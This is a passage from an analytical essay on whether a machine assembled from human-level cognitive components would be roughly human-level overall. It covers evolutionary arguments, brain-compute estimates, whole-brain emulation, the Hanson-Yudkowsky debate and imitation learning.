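Bostrom and Sandberg turn the suspicion behind Algernon's law into a test. For any proposed improvement to human beings, they ask why we have not already evolved that way. They call this the evolutionary optimality challenge, and Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) published an updated version under the title *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*.

They accept three kinds of explanation for why evolution hasn't already made an improvement. Conditions may have changed since our ancestors' time, so that the old compromise between two goods is no longer the best one. We may want something other than the largest number of descendants. Or evolution may have been unable to make the improvement, because no living cell could produce it, because every small step towards it did harm, or because there was too little time. Their example of harmful steps is the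 appendix. It is prone to dangerous infection, and people might have been better off without one, but a smaller appendix gets infected more often. Selection therefore works against shrinking it, and evolution can't remove it in a single step.

All three answers can apply to a single component or to the way components connect.

| Why evolution didn't do it | A component | A feature of the architecture |
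|---|---|---|
| Conditions changed | Arithmetic, for people who once needed to count only to five or ten | How easily a noise or movement interrupts a train of thought |
| Different goals | Mathematical talent beyond what helped people reproduce | The power of boredom to end a task |
| Out of reach | Calculation on silicon chips | Direct control by deliberation over what memory stores |

The components and the interruption example come from Bostrom and Sandberg, and the boredom and memory control come from Yudkowsky's paper. The right-hand column can change the answer to this report's question, but the middle column can't, because it describes machines with better parts and the question assumes that every part scores 1.

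Distractibility is probably the best example of a trait that helped our ancestors but that a machine might need less of. On the savannah, a person absorbed in thought might miss a leopard, so being easy to interrupt helped people survive. A machine doing a shop's accounts in a locked room faces no such danger. Its builder could raise the threshold for interruption, and the machine would finish more long jobs without any improvement in its eyesight, memory or planning.

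Boredom is harder to judge. Yudkowsky suggested that people who could edit their own minds would want to be able to turn it down while doing their taxes. Bostrom and Sandberg would first want to know how that ability would have reduced a person's reproduction, since being unable to explain why it didn't evolve suggests that we have missed something important. Part of the explanation may be that boredom stops people from persisting with hopeless tasks. A machine without boredom or a substitute for it might count the same shelf all night. The builder has to keep this useful function and remove only the part that served ancestral conditions.

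Memory control is the most ambitious and least certain case. It would require changing memory and deliberation at the same time, and a planner is better than natural selection at making simultaneous changes. But nobody knows whether only the small steps towards it were harmful, as with shrinking the appendix, or whether the finished arrangement would be harmful too.

A larger difficulty is that Bostrom and Sandberg were writing about modifying people. They argue that we can sometimes improve on evolution's work with far less skill than evolution's, just as fitting a car with new wheels for icy roads is much easier than designing the car. Copying the brain's architecture and making it less distractible is a modification of this kind, but connecting human-level parts according to a new plan is more like designing the car. The heuristic gives no reason for confidence in such a plan, and Bostrom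 and Sandberg warn that evolution has often achieved with primitive means what engineers still can't do with advanced ones.

### What our own existence tells us

According to a popular argument, designing human-level intelligence can't be extremely hard, because evolution did it blindly. The philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec have both used this argument to claim that human-level AI is feasible within this century. The difficulty of the problem also matters for architecture. If a blind process can solve the problem easily, the problem probably has many solutions, and there is little reason to think the brain's is especially good. If the problem is extremely hard, workable architectures are rare, and a builder who departs from the brain's may end up with excellent parts that don't form a mind.

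Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, compare a universe where most planets with life develop human-level intelligence with one where only 1 planet in $10^{1000}$ does. They explain why the fact that we evolved may not help us work out which kind of universe we live in. In both, everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, because the other planets have no one to ask it.

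Whether this cancels the evidence completely depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people, and if it lands tails, a thousand. You wake up as one of these people, without knowing how the coin landed. On one view, the *self-sampling assumption*, you should reason as if you were a random member of whichever group exists, so heads and tails are still equally likely. If you add the *self-indication assumption*, you also favour possibilities that contain more observers, so tails is 100 times as likely as heads.

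On the first view, our existence is no evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve, because every evolved civilisation would see that intelligence had evolved, whichever universe it was in. The second view makes the easy universe $10^{1000}$ times as likely as before, enough to overwhelm any contrary evidence from biology. Shulman and Bostrom remark that some people will object to drawing so strong a conclusion from almost no observation, and I sympathise with them.

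On the first view, the evidence has to come from things that didn't need to happen for us to exist. Octopuses, crows and elephants all show complex learning, memory and tool use, yet the last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Since these abilities evolved repeatedly, they can't be extremely hard to evolve from that starting point. This is better evidence about the components than about the whole, because only one surviving lineage has combined them at the human level. That doesn't necessarily show the combination is hard to evolve, since the first species to reach it may prevent others from following. In a set of slides, Shulman adds that the common ancestor's brain architecture may have been unusually easy to extend by luck, in which case all these animals inherited that advantage.

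The timing of human evolution is some evidence against treating the brain's final arrangement as a rare find that no engineer could match. Suppose intelligence requires several very unlikely steps in sequence before a planet becomes uninhabitable. On the rare planets where all of them happen in time, the steps tend to be spaced fairly evenly, even if some are much harder than others. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees only 6 million years ago, so we can say with high confidence that at most one such step has happened since then. If the model is right, the final stage of assembling a human mind was mostly ordinary selection, with at most one extremely lucky step.

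### Direction and size

Whether the result is above or below human level therefore depends on the builder's approach. A builder who copies the brain's architecture starts at a $W$ of 1, and can probably get slightly above it by removing features that suited the savannah better than the job. A builder who starts from a new design can use every test to measure intelligence, whereas Shulman and Bostrom note that much of natural selection went into things like the contest between immune systems and parasites. But no one will have tested the complete assembly before it is first switched on, so a new design seems more likely to fall below human level at first, even if it has more room for improvement than the brain does.

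It is harder to say how far from 1 the result would be, because we have no measurement of how much any of evolution's weaknesses impairs an ordinary adult. The range could be wide. In the previous section's checking example, a person who catches 90% of their mistakes finishes 36% of thousand-step jobs. A machine that catches 99% has a $W$ of 2.5, and one that catches 91% has a $W$ of 1.1. A badly connected machine that catches half its mistakes finishes fewer than one job in a hundred, so its $W$ is about 0.02. On jobs like these, $W$ cannot exceed 2.8, the score for finishing every job, but a bad architecture can bring it close to 0.

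## How much depends on what the mind runs on?

A builder who copies the brain's architecture exactly still has to choose what to make it from. This choice is the last term in the combining rule, the implementation level $I$. Chips perform single steps millions of times faster than neurons, but a machine may need most of that speed just to bring its components to the level of an ordinary adult, where the question fixes them. Only the advantages left over after that can raise the level of the whole.

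### Three levels of description

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr argued that we have to describe an information-processing system at three levels: the task (what the system works out and why), the algorithm (the steps it follows and how it represents the information), and the physical implementation. Marr's example was a cash register, whose task is addition. It might add the way children learn to at school, starting with the units and carrying the tens, or it might add in binary. Gears, transistors or a clerk with a pencil can carry out either method.

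A test score measures only how well a component does a task, so components that all score 1 could still run on different machinery. That machinery can still affect the whole system through anything the tests don't measure. For example, the digit test lasts a few seconds, so it doesn't show whether the digits would still be stored a year later or how quickly the planner could read them.

Knowing the machinery doesn't reveal the algorithm. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) describes a study in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording simulated the 6502, a simple microprocessor, so that they could observe and alter any part of it. Using standard neuroscience methods, they found interesting structure in the data but couldn't meaningfully explain how the chip organises its processing. Moving a mind from neurons to chips may therefore require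 copying parts of the brain's workings without understanding them.

### What chips should do better

Yudkowsky's 2002 paper listed the advantages a machine mind could have over a human one. The best known is speed at steps that must be done in sequence. Yudkowsky put the limit for neurons at about 200 firings a second, so a half-second thought contains at most about 100 neural steps in a row. A chip that performs two billion steps a second completes a billion in that time. Because much of thinking consists of many things happening at once, he didn't conclude that a whole machine mind would think ten million times faster than a person. He expected the largest gain in simple, routine deliberation, such as checking a pile of invoices, which might run orders of magnitude faster than more demanding thought.

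Assuming human-level components rules out some of this speed. If the machine's planner solves the stacking puzzle in a tenth of the usual time, it scores above 1 on a timed test and is no longer merely human-level. But the speed of communication between components still matters. A planner that can consult memory a thousand times during one decision should overlook less than one that can consult it three times, even if the two memories are equally good.

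Another advantage of a mind that runs on a computer is that it can be given more hardware, whereas a human brain has a typical maximum size and loses neurons with age. Yudkowsky cites an estimate that the prefrontal region, which is important for planning, grew about sixfold relative to other primates over the five million years of human evolution. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, it grows sixfold in 3.9 years. He grants that intelligence depends more on software than on hardware. The sixfold figure does not measure how much more intelligent a computer six times larger would be.

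Machines might also share thoughts, memories and skills directly, in the form in which they store them, while people have to put everything into words. Yudkowsky remarks that six people have a fair advantage over one person, but one person has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees. If machines could pool their hardware into one large mind, they might not need to work as a group. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, adds that sharing is easiest between copies, because they use the same concepts, and that a machine can transfer a skill only if the skill is separable from the rest of its mind. Within a single mind, direct sharing would let vision pass the planner a complete picture of the shelf instead of just a summary.

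Computer hardware also makes it easier for a machine to inspect itself. A computer can record every step it executes and copy its own state exactly, and a brain can do neither. A shopkeeping machine that ordered forty tins too few could look up which belief led to the order and when it acquired that belief. That should help it catch more of its mistakes.

The last of these advantages is the ability to add senses for new domains, such as the codic cortex from the 1998 essay. Sotala compares such a sense to vision, which lets us recognise a blue object as blue under both yellow and red light, although the light reaching the eye is different. A sense for code would let a mind recognise two differently written programs for the same sequence of numbers as the same thing. However, it would improve the mind by adding a new component to the human set, so it can't show what the human set achieves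 alone.

Yudkowsky himself warned that the strengths of ordinary programs might not carry over to a real AI, which he said "is not a computer program any more than a human is a cell". A person can't have 200 thoughts a second, even though their neurons can fire that often. Similarly, a mind running on a chip that multiplies without error could still make mistakes in long division.

### What neurons do cheaply

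The same paper counts neurons' built-in pattern completion as a human advantage. A person who glimpses the corner of a familiar tin recognises the whole tin without effort. This ability comes from the chemistry of the cells. The roughly $10^{14}$ synapses, or connections between neurons, all work at the same time.

Chips can trade speed for parallelism by doing one job after another very quickly. Yudkowsky notes that neurons can't make the opposite trade. But it is an expensive trade. Suppose a single processor performs two billion operations a second and needs one operation to update one synapse. To update all $10^{14}$ once, it would take

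$$\frac{10^{14}}{2 \times 10^{9}} = 50{,}000 \text{ seconds,}$$

or nearly fourteen hours. The chip is ten million times faster than a neuron at each step, and it would still be hopelessly slow at being a brain. Real machines use many processors at once, which helps, but then the builder is paying for parallelism that neurons supply for the price of food.

This is the main reason transistor speed alone proves so little. A machine that imitates the brain's parallel work may use up its whole speed advantage before its components reach 1, while one that uses a different algorithm, better suited to chips, may have a lot of speed to spare.

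### Power, efficiency and intelligence

Yudkowsky had already tried to capture this trade-off in his 1998 reply to More. He described a machine mind by its computing power, its intelligence, and its efficiency, meaning how much intelligence the design gets out of a given amount of power. A more intelligent machine can do more to improve its own code and so become more efficient.

He gave no equation, but his examples need only a very simple one. Let the brain's power be 1 and its efficiency be 1. A design with efficiency $e$ then needs power

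$$P = \frac{1}{e}$$

to match a human mind. In his pessimistic case, the builders don't know how the genes wire a brain, and their awkward imitation has an efficiency of 0.01. It needs a hundred times the brain's power. Yudkowsky imagined it using 10% of the worldwide Internet twenty years later, and still running "at glacial speeds". If the design later reached the brain's efficiency, the old mind would need a power of only 1. It would occupy 1% of the hardware, and the other 99% would be free.

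In Yudkowsky's optimistic case, the human programmers do better than the genes, and an efficiency of 10 lets the machine reach human-equivalent ability on a tenth of the brain's power, with no hardware to spare. He thought its intelligence might stay at the human level for years, "through two or three additional doublings of power". At eighteen months per doubling, that is three to four and a half years. His upper limit of ten years would allow nearly seven doublings, or about a hundred times the original power, so a machine still at the human level by then would be using its hardware remarkably poorly.

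Oddly, the worse design has more room to grow, but neither machine is transhuman when first switched on. The crude one is unlikely even to reach the human level. The efficient one still lacks some human abilities, so it isn't built entirely from human-level parts. The spare 99% becomes available only after someone, perhaps the machine itself, improves the design.

If the software arrives later than the hardware, computers much larger than necessary may already be available, a situation Sotala discusses as "hardware overhang". From the first day, a builder could run a human-level design on a hundred times the hardware it needs.

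What would that buy? The 1998 model has intelligence rising with power but doesn't specify by how much. Sotala uses Amdahl's law, a standard result about computers, to show why the gain in speed may be small. If a share $r$ of a job can be split among $n$ processors and the rest has to be done in sequence, the job runs faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1 - r) + r/n}$$

A hundred processors do a job about 9 times faster than one if 90% of the work can be split among them, and just under 2 times faster if only half can. Extra processors can instead let the machine handle a larger problem in the same time. Sotala suggests that a mind could use them as something like a bigger working memory, to consider more things before each decision. But a working memory that holds twenty digits is no longer human-level, so this gain also comes from improving a component beyond human level.

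### How much computing does a brain do?

The model uses one brain as its unit of power, and nobody knows how large that unit is. Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts and compared several methods of estimating its size in floating-point operations (additions, multiplications and similar steps) per second.

The most common method is to count signals. The physicist Max Tegmark, whom Carlsmith cites, multiplied about $10^{11}$ neurons by $10^4$ connections each and by one firing a second, which gives $10^{15}$ signals a second. A computer would need $10^{15}$ operations a second if imitating each signal took one operation, or $10^{17}$ if it took a hundred. The computer also has to work out when each neuron fires. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a set of equations for this, takes about 1,200 operations per neuron for every thousandth of a second, or $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ a second for the whole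 brain. Simpler models reduce that to $10^{15}$ or even $10^{13}$, and Carlsmith's best guess is that a machine could perform the brain's tasks without the full equations.

A different method starts from a part of the nervous system that engineers can already imitate. Moravec estimated that the retina's work takes $10^9$ calculations a second and scaled this up to $10^{14}$ for the whole brain. Physics also sets an upper limit, because erasing a bit of information requires a minimum amount of energy. One estimate based on this minimum is that the brain can perform at most about $2 \times 10^{22}$ irreversible operations a second.

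Carlsmith concludes that $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ operations a second is a plausible range for matching the human brain. He thinks $10^{15}$ is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and sees less than a 10% chance that more than $10^{21}$ is needed. He calls these back-of-the-envelope figures and says that neuroscientists have no consensus. He is also estimating what would be enough, so the minimum could be far lower. He compares the problem to studying an old steel bridge to learn how many bricks a new one needs, which might show that 100,000 would do but not whether a better bridge could use half as many.

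If the unit is $10^{15}$ operations a second, Yudkowsky's crude design needs $10^{17}$ and his efficient one needs $10^{14}$. In 2020 the Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, could supply enough operations for the crude design, and a single graphics chip costing about $10,000 could supply enough for the efficient one, as long as memory and communication kept up. In 2002 Yudkowsky thought the brain had far more raw power than any supercomputer, but if Carlsmith is right, that advantage was gone within two decades.

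But his plausible range covers a factor of 10,000, and Yudkowsky's two cases are only a factor of 1,000 apart. A computer that performs $10^{16}$ operations a second has the power of a thousand brains if the low end of the range is right, and a tenth of a brain if the high end is. So even a builder who knows exactly how fast the computer is can't use the estimates to determine which of the two cases applies.

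Part of the later debate concerns how close neurons come to the physical limits of efficient computation. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a forum post, puts the minimum energy for multiplying two eight-bit numbers digitally below 0.32 electronvolts. At 0.32 electronvolts each, the brain's 20 watts could power about $4 \times 10^{20}$ multiplications a second, some 400,000 times Carlsmith's central figure. The comparison leaves out the energy needed to move information around, which is also in dispute. It gives some reason to think that machinery far more efficient than neurons is physically possible, but it doesn't show that anyone can build it. Greater energy efficiency would also make a machine cheaper to run without making it better at work such as shopkeeping.

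### The same mind on a chip

*Whole-brain emulation* would isolate the effect of the machinery. The idea is to scan a person's brain in enough detail that software can reproduce its working, and then run the software. The parts and their connections stay the same and only the material changes:

$$W_{\text{emulation}} = f(1, 1, \ldots, 1;\ A_{\text{brain}}, I_{\text{chip}})$$

If the copy is faithful and runs at the ordinary speed, $W$ is 1. Each simulated neuron responds to its inputs as the original did, so the emulated shopkeeper orders the same tins and makes the same mistakes. Because transistors add nothing by themselves, anyone who expects a transhuman mind from human parts on a chip has to identify something the chip makes possible and the builder uses.

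Faithful copying would also take a great deal of computation, because it reproduces the brain's machinery and not just the tasks the brain performs. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated how much it would take at different levels of detail in a 2008 roadmap for emulation, and Carlsmith reports their estimates.

| What the software reproduces | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Human task performance, by any method (Carlsmith's central estimate) | $10^{15}$ |
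| A network of individual firing neurons | $10^{18}$ |
| The chemistry inside the cells | $10^{25}$ |
| The random behaviour of single molecules | $10^{43}$ |

In an informal poll at a workshop on emulation, the consensus seemed to be that an emulation would need a level of detail between the second and third rows, though Carlsmith points out that people who attend such workshops are not a random sample. If the consensus is right, an emulation would need between a thousand and ten billion times as much computing as Carlsmith's central estimate. It would be a very crude design in Yudkowsky's sense, even though it would contain the best-tested mind available.

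It's also not known for certain which details to copy. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet as of 2020, according to Carlsmith, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. A map of the connections isn't enough, and an emulation that left out something important might have a $W$ well below 1.

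A faithful emulation would have at least one advantage at ordinary speed. Sotala describes a proposal by Carl Shulman to save a copy of an emulated worker while the worker is rested and motivated. When the worker tires, the operators delete the tired version and start again from the saved one. All the work would then be done by a rested, motivated worker, with no change to any component or connection. But the restarted worker remembers nothing that happened after the copy was made. This hardly matters for unrelated tax returns, but it would be a serious problem in a shop, where the worker needs to know what arrived yesterday.

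### Faster or better?

The more obvious thing to do with an emulation is to run it faster. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes two kinds of superintelligence. A *speed superintelligence* can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. A faithful emulation running at a thousand times normal speed would be a speed superintelligence, which is roughly what Vinge had called weak superhumanity.

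Small differences in speed can still be valuable. Sotala calculates that a mind running 10% faster than its rivals gains more than an extra month every year. A fast mind can also use the extra time to catch more of its mistakes. Suppose a person doing the earlier thousand-step jobs catches 90% of mistakes, and an emulation is fast enough to check every step twice before the deadline. If its second check catches 90% of what the first one missed, the emulation catches 99% of its mistakes, which is enough for a $W$ of 2.5. But if the second check misses the same mistakes as the first, as often happens when people reread their own work, the extra speed doesn't improve its accuracy.

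A person with more time could also check everything twice and would do just as well, so the emulation is ahead in this example only because of the deadline. Its lead also depends on how much of the job is thinking. A shopkeeper spends much of the day waiting for customers and deliveries, which wouldn't arrive sooner if the shopkeeper thought faster. If half the time is spent waiting, thinking a thousand times faster only about doubles the work done, by the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law. A mathematician who needs only time and a notebook would get almost a thousand times as much done.

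But more time doesn't always lead to a solution. Some problems may require a person to see a connection between twenty facts at once, and someone who can hold only seven in mind may study them for centuries without noticing it. Writing things down and learning both help, so it is hard to say how many problems would remain out of reach. A fast ordinary mind would still fail at those, so the more of them there are, the less a speed superintelligence could achieve and the more the difference between speed and quality matters in practice.

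Yudkowsky claimed in 1998 that extra computing power could improve the quality of thought as well as its speed. He thought that giving more neurons to one human ability would make it faster, widen its search and reduce the effort of using it. Most importantly, it would let the person perceive things in finer detail. For example, he thought six billion people who know a trillion words could be at a disadvantage against an AI that has heard only a hundred words but has worked out the concept of a letter. He admitted that the claim was hard to prove without further experiments. Sotala cites correlations between brain size and intelligence within rats, within humans and across species. These fit Yudkowsky's claim but don't show what happens when someone enlarges one ability in a finished mind. Even if Yudkowsky was right, a machine with finer perception would have a better-than-human component,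 and the question is about machines with human-level components.

If a machine's components all stay at human level, the quality of its thinking can improve only through an architecture that chips can support but neurons can't, such as a planner that reads memory directly or a complete record of why the mind did what it did. A brain emulation has neither, because it copies the brain's connections. A builder who wants these features has to change the design, and then can no longer be sure that the parts will work together as well as they do in a person.

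## Why might human-level parts give a roughly human-level mind?

A mind whose design differs from the brain's could end up above or below human level. Several arguments suggest that the gap would be small, and the oldest comes from More's exchange with Yudkowsky.

### A limit that everyone runs into

Yudkowsky offers a stronger version of More's doubt, suggesting that the similar intelligence of all human beings may be a sign of a general bottleneck. On that view, anyone guessing where machine intelligence will stop advancing could reasonably pick "the same place as all the other sentients".

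He used "halt" to mean a point where improvements stop producing further improvements. If each round of self-improvement brings half as much as the one before, and the first brings 10 points, the total gain never exceeds 20. Longer searches might restart the machine's progress, but perhaps not if the cause lies deep in its architecture.

This describes how a machine develops after it is switched on. It applies to a newly assembled machine only if people are limited by their parts. More thought that even a very fast human-level mind would have a limited imagination and trouble with long chains of reasoning. If a planner can weigh only seven things at once, it may overlook the same solutions no matter how quickly memory delivers those seven. Better connections would then help very little, and $W$ could not rise much above 1.

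Yudkowsky answered that any limit constrains the genetic process that wires the brain, not an engineer. He expected that process to be able to tune a circuit, but thought it very unlikely that it could invent a new architecture.

That argument works well if the limit is in the wiring, but not at all if it is in the parts. A working memory that holds seven items still holds seven if an engineer did the wiring, and the machine in question has such a memory. Neither man had evidence about which kind of limit applies to people.

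*A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which Yudkowsky wrote for MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute) in answer to an essay by the AI researcher François Chollet, gives another explanation of why people are so alike. Complex mental machinery has to be nearly universal in a species, for the same reason that selection can't assemble an eye from five uncommon genes. People differ in details, like cars of the same model with different trim. If so, the billions of people who have lived are one test of one architecture, and their similarity is poor evidence of a limit on other architectures, however wide or narrow the human range turns out to be.

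Chollet's essay suggested a limit that would not depend on genes. As the reply quotes him, "a brain with smarter parts will have more trouble coordinating them". He also doubted it was a coincidence that people with very high IQs are more prone to certain mental illnesses, which would make sense if they were near the limit of the brain's design.

Yudkowsky asked why the same reasoning wouldn't prove that people can't be much smarter than chimpanzees. He added that human ancestors' brains kept growing over the last few million years, which suggests that each increase in brain size brought a larger benefit than the last, with no sign of a coordination problem that cancelled the gains. He would expect unusually clever chimpanzees to be more prone to mental illness too, since any animal far from the norm for its species is more likely to break down.

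Chollet's coordination problem gets worse as the parts get smarter, so it matters less for this machine, whose parts are no smarter than those of a human brain. The brain is proof that parts at this level can cooperate at least as well as ours do.

A firm ceiling at the human level would rule out a transhuman result, but a badly wired machine could still fall far below it. The ceiling would imply a $W$ near 1 only if the builders kept improving the machine until further work was no longer worthwhile, whereas the question is about the machine they first switch on.

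### Abilities that need a whole mind behind them

Some abilities can hardly be human-level unless nearly all the others are too. Following any conversation is one example. A customer who comes in for tinned peaches might ask a machine shopkeeper whether her landlord can evict her, what was funny about a joke on the radio, and why her son won't speak to her. To keep up as well as an adult would, the machine needs most of what an adult knows and can do. The same is true of planning a career, which takes some knowledge of oneself, other people and what employers may want in ten years.

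If abilities like these go on the list of components, the human-level conclusion follows by definition. In the extreme case, somebody adds a component $c_n$ and defines it as doing whatever an adult can do, about as well. Then

$$c_n = W,$$

and anyone who assumes that $c_n$ is 1 has assumed that $W$ is 1. The combining rule has played no part in it. Two lists of components show the difference.

| Narrow list | Wide list |
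|---|---|
| Repeating seven digits | Everything on the narrow list |
| Naming the objects in a photograph | Following any conversation |
| Answering questions about a page of prose | Planning a career |
| Recalling a route a week later | Learning a new trade |
| Solving a stacking puzzle | Making all the other abilities work together |

A machine that scores 1 on everything in the wide list is a human-level mind, leaving only the question of how to build it. But a machine that scores 1 on the narrow list could still be an average shopkeeper, a hopeless one or one better than any living person, like the three described at the start.

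The wide list of abilities can also mislead people who expect a transhuman machine. If the human abilities of Yudkowsky's 1998 machine include those that need a whole mind, the machine is already at the human level before a chip's speed and exactness add anything, and we needn't ask whether its parts cooperate.

Engineers also seem unlikely to build a machine that scores exactly 1 on every item in the wide list, because a machine's abilities are likely to be uneven. Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*, an entry in an online reference work, advises against the term "human-equivalent" because it suggests a human balance of abilities. By the time a machine can follow any conversation as well as an adult, it will probably be far better than an adult at arithmetic.

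*Integration*, or making the other abilities work together, is the hardest entry to classify. If it means that the parts work together as well as a person's do, then scoring it at 1 sets the architecture's effect to the human value, and the conclusion is again true by definition. But integration also includes specific skills that psychologists can test, such as remembering seven digits while sorting cards or finding a mistake in one's own addition.

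Whether the list includes one such skill can matter a lot. If catching mistakes is on it, a machine that scores 1 on that skill finishes 90% of the earlier hundred-step jobs, as a person does. If it isn't, a machine whose listed parts are just as good might finish anywhere from 37% to 100% of the jobs.

Each further round of such tests that the machine passed would leave less room for surprises. Ten components make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, so a tester could check whether the machine handles every pair as well as a person does, and then every group of three. Testing all ten together on long and varied work would amount to testing the whole machine.

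The list of components therefore needs a limit, and the shop example suggests a reasonable one. An ability can count as a component if a machine could have it at the human level and still be hopeless at running the shop. Finding an error in a sum and remembering digits while sorting cards both pass this test. Following any conversation probably doesn't, and integration as a whole certainly doesn't. If the list leaves those two out, the claim that human-level parts give a roughly human-level mind needs evidence, as any other answer would.

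### Knowledge and culture

No shopkeeper invented arithmetic, bookkeeping and the price tag. Someone with the same brain who had grown up without any of them would run a shop badly, if at all. If most human competence comes from what earlier people worked out, a machine that learns from the same stock of knowledge should end up about as competent as we are, and its wiring should matter less than the previous sections assumed. The combining rule has no place for this, so it needs another term, $K$, for what the mind knows:

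$$W = f(1, 1, \ldots, 1;\ A, I, K)$$

The argument is that $K$ does most of the work and that the machine's $K$ would be much the same as ours.

The dispute between knowledge and architecture goes back partly to EURISKO, a 1980s program that improved some of its own methods. Yudkowsky wrote in 1998 that it could not program new domains for itself, and he took this as a precedent for machines getting stuck until they understand their own architecture. Douglas Lenat, who wrote EURISKO, decided the trouble was that it knew too little, and he went on to build Cyc, a huge store of common-sense knowledge that people entered by hand. In 1993 he and his colleague R. V. Guha wrote that researchers could get only so far by adjusting architecture, implementation and representation, and that sooner or later someone had to supply the content. In this report's terms, they were saying that $A$ and $I$ are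 not enough without $K$.

Hanson defended Lenat's view in 2008, in a debate with Yudkowsky about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Hanson's opening example was the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and then use those to build still better ones. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If a few key insights were enough, the team should have advanced far faster than everyone else. Instead it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

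If minds are like tools in this respect, a clever architecture is one of the few key insights, and a machine that has it still lacks the thousands of small ones. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, Hanson describes intelligence as having many tools that are not fully general. He also thinks the research on human uniqueness shows that language and cultural evolution came from several modest improvements to the brain, with no clear difference in architecture.

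That last claim could support either side. It may mean that architecture matters little, because humans developed all of culture without a new one. But if a few modest changes to the brain were enough to start language and culture, modest changes to a machine's architecture might also greatly affect what it can do.

Chollet made a similar argument using individual lives. He wrote that children who grow up outside human culture "don't develop any human intelligence" (quoted in MIRI's reply). He also argued that a gifted person 10,000 years ago would probably have spoken one language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. He concluded that even a machine with a superhuman brain, living in a human body in the modern world, would be unlikely to become more capable than a smart person today.

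Yudkowsky was arguing against Chollet, but one of his examples supports Chollet's view. Somebody in 1517 who was shown the design of a modern air conditioner would not have recognised it as a way to cool a house, because nobody yet knew how pressure affects temperature. People in 2017 could solve the problem with much the same brains.

The neglected children are weaker evidence than they seem. A child who never learned language is missing a component, so the case doesn't show what happens when all the components are present and only the wiring differs. Yudkowsky raised a separate objection, that the part of the brain that handles vision also develops badly in a child who never sees anything, yet nobody thinks light contains the skill of seeing. Children have always grown up with both light and company, so our genes could come to depend on both. The harm from losing either one therefore doesn't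 show how much of the skill comes from outside.

Chollet also denied that any intelligence is truly general, citing a theorem that no method beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that the real world is full of regularities, unlike a random sample of all possible problems, and that some minds can find more kinds of regularity than others.

His example was predicting a coin. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula from probability theory, says that after $M$ heads and $N$ tails the chance of heads on the next toss is

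$$\frac{M + 1}{M + N + 2}.$$

Laplace's rule starts by estimating the chance of heads at one half. If the coin lands heads 73% of the time, then after a typical hundred tosses the rule's estimate is $74/102$, or about 72.5%. That is almost as good as a rule with 73% built in, and Laplace's rule would work just as well for any other bias. So a general method can sometimes replace specialised knowledge after very little experience.

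But if the tosses repeat the pattern heads, tails, tails without end, Laplace's rule settles on a one-third chance of heads. Someone who relies on it can do no better than guess tails every time and be wrong on every third toss. A person who watches the same tosses soon sees the pattern and is hardly ever wrong again.

This seems to me the best answer to the argument from culture. $K$ depends on the mind that acquires it, and two minds can learn very different amounts from the same library. The answer is only partial for a machine with human-level parts, because spotting patterns is arguably one of those parts, and at a score of 1 the machine spots the same patterns a person does. The difference would have to come from the connections between the parts. For example, something the machine read about spoilage on Monday might or might not come to mind when it orders fruit on Friday.

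Yudkowsky's most dramatic example was the game of Go. Human masters learn from recorded games and from older masters, and he thought that not even von Neumann could have beaten them by working out the game alone. AlphaGo, a program that beat top professionals, first learned from human games. Less than two years later, its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and a much simpler architecture, and taught itself in three days to play far better than any person. Yudkowsky saw no sharp difference between learning Go this way and learning how to reason or do science.

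One important difference is that a Go program gets a definite result at the end of each game and can play another at once. A shopkeeper who drops a supplier may have to wait a year to find out whether that was wise, and will never know how the year would have gone otherwise.

Hanson, who favored Cyc, expected machines that could use it to arrive well before machines that could use ordinary human writing. Instead, large language models learned from ordinary writing. In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate, one commenter recalls that Hanson's view seemed to rule out the success of deep learning, the method behind these models, because each skill was supposed to need a lot of custom engineering. The general method did work, but by absorbing an enormous amount of human knowledge, so Lenat may have been right that content was the bottleneck, even though typing it in by hand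 was the wrong way to get it.

### Learning from human examples

A machine that learns from human writing may also get its level of ability from that writing. In the basic form of training, the system sees part of something a person wrote or did and learns to predict the rest. It scores better the more closely it imitates people, including their mistakes. If the same training shapes both the parts and their connections, a bad connection will produce behaviour unlike a human's, which the training then corrects. A perfect imitation of an ordinary shopkeeper has a $W$ of 1, whatever the machine's architecture, because that is the shopkeeper's level.

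In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether imitators can play chess better than the people they imitate. They trained small neural networks on games that people had played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023. One network learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from players rated up to 1300, and a third from players rated up to 1500. The networks received each game as a string of moves and a result, without the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. To measure their strength, the researchers had each network play 300 games against Stockfish, a chess engine, at three levels of difficulty. A network lost if it failed five times to produce a legal move.

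The result depended on a setting called *temperature*. For each position, a network assigns a probability to every possible move. At a temperature of 1, it picks moves at random with those probabilities, so it plays a popular move often and a rare blunder occasionally. Near 0, it almost always plays the most probable move.

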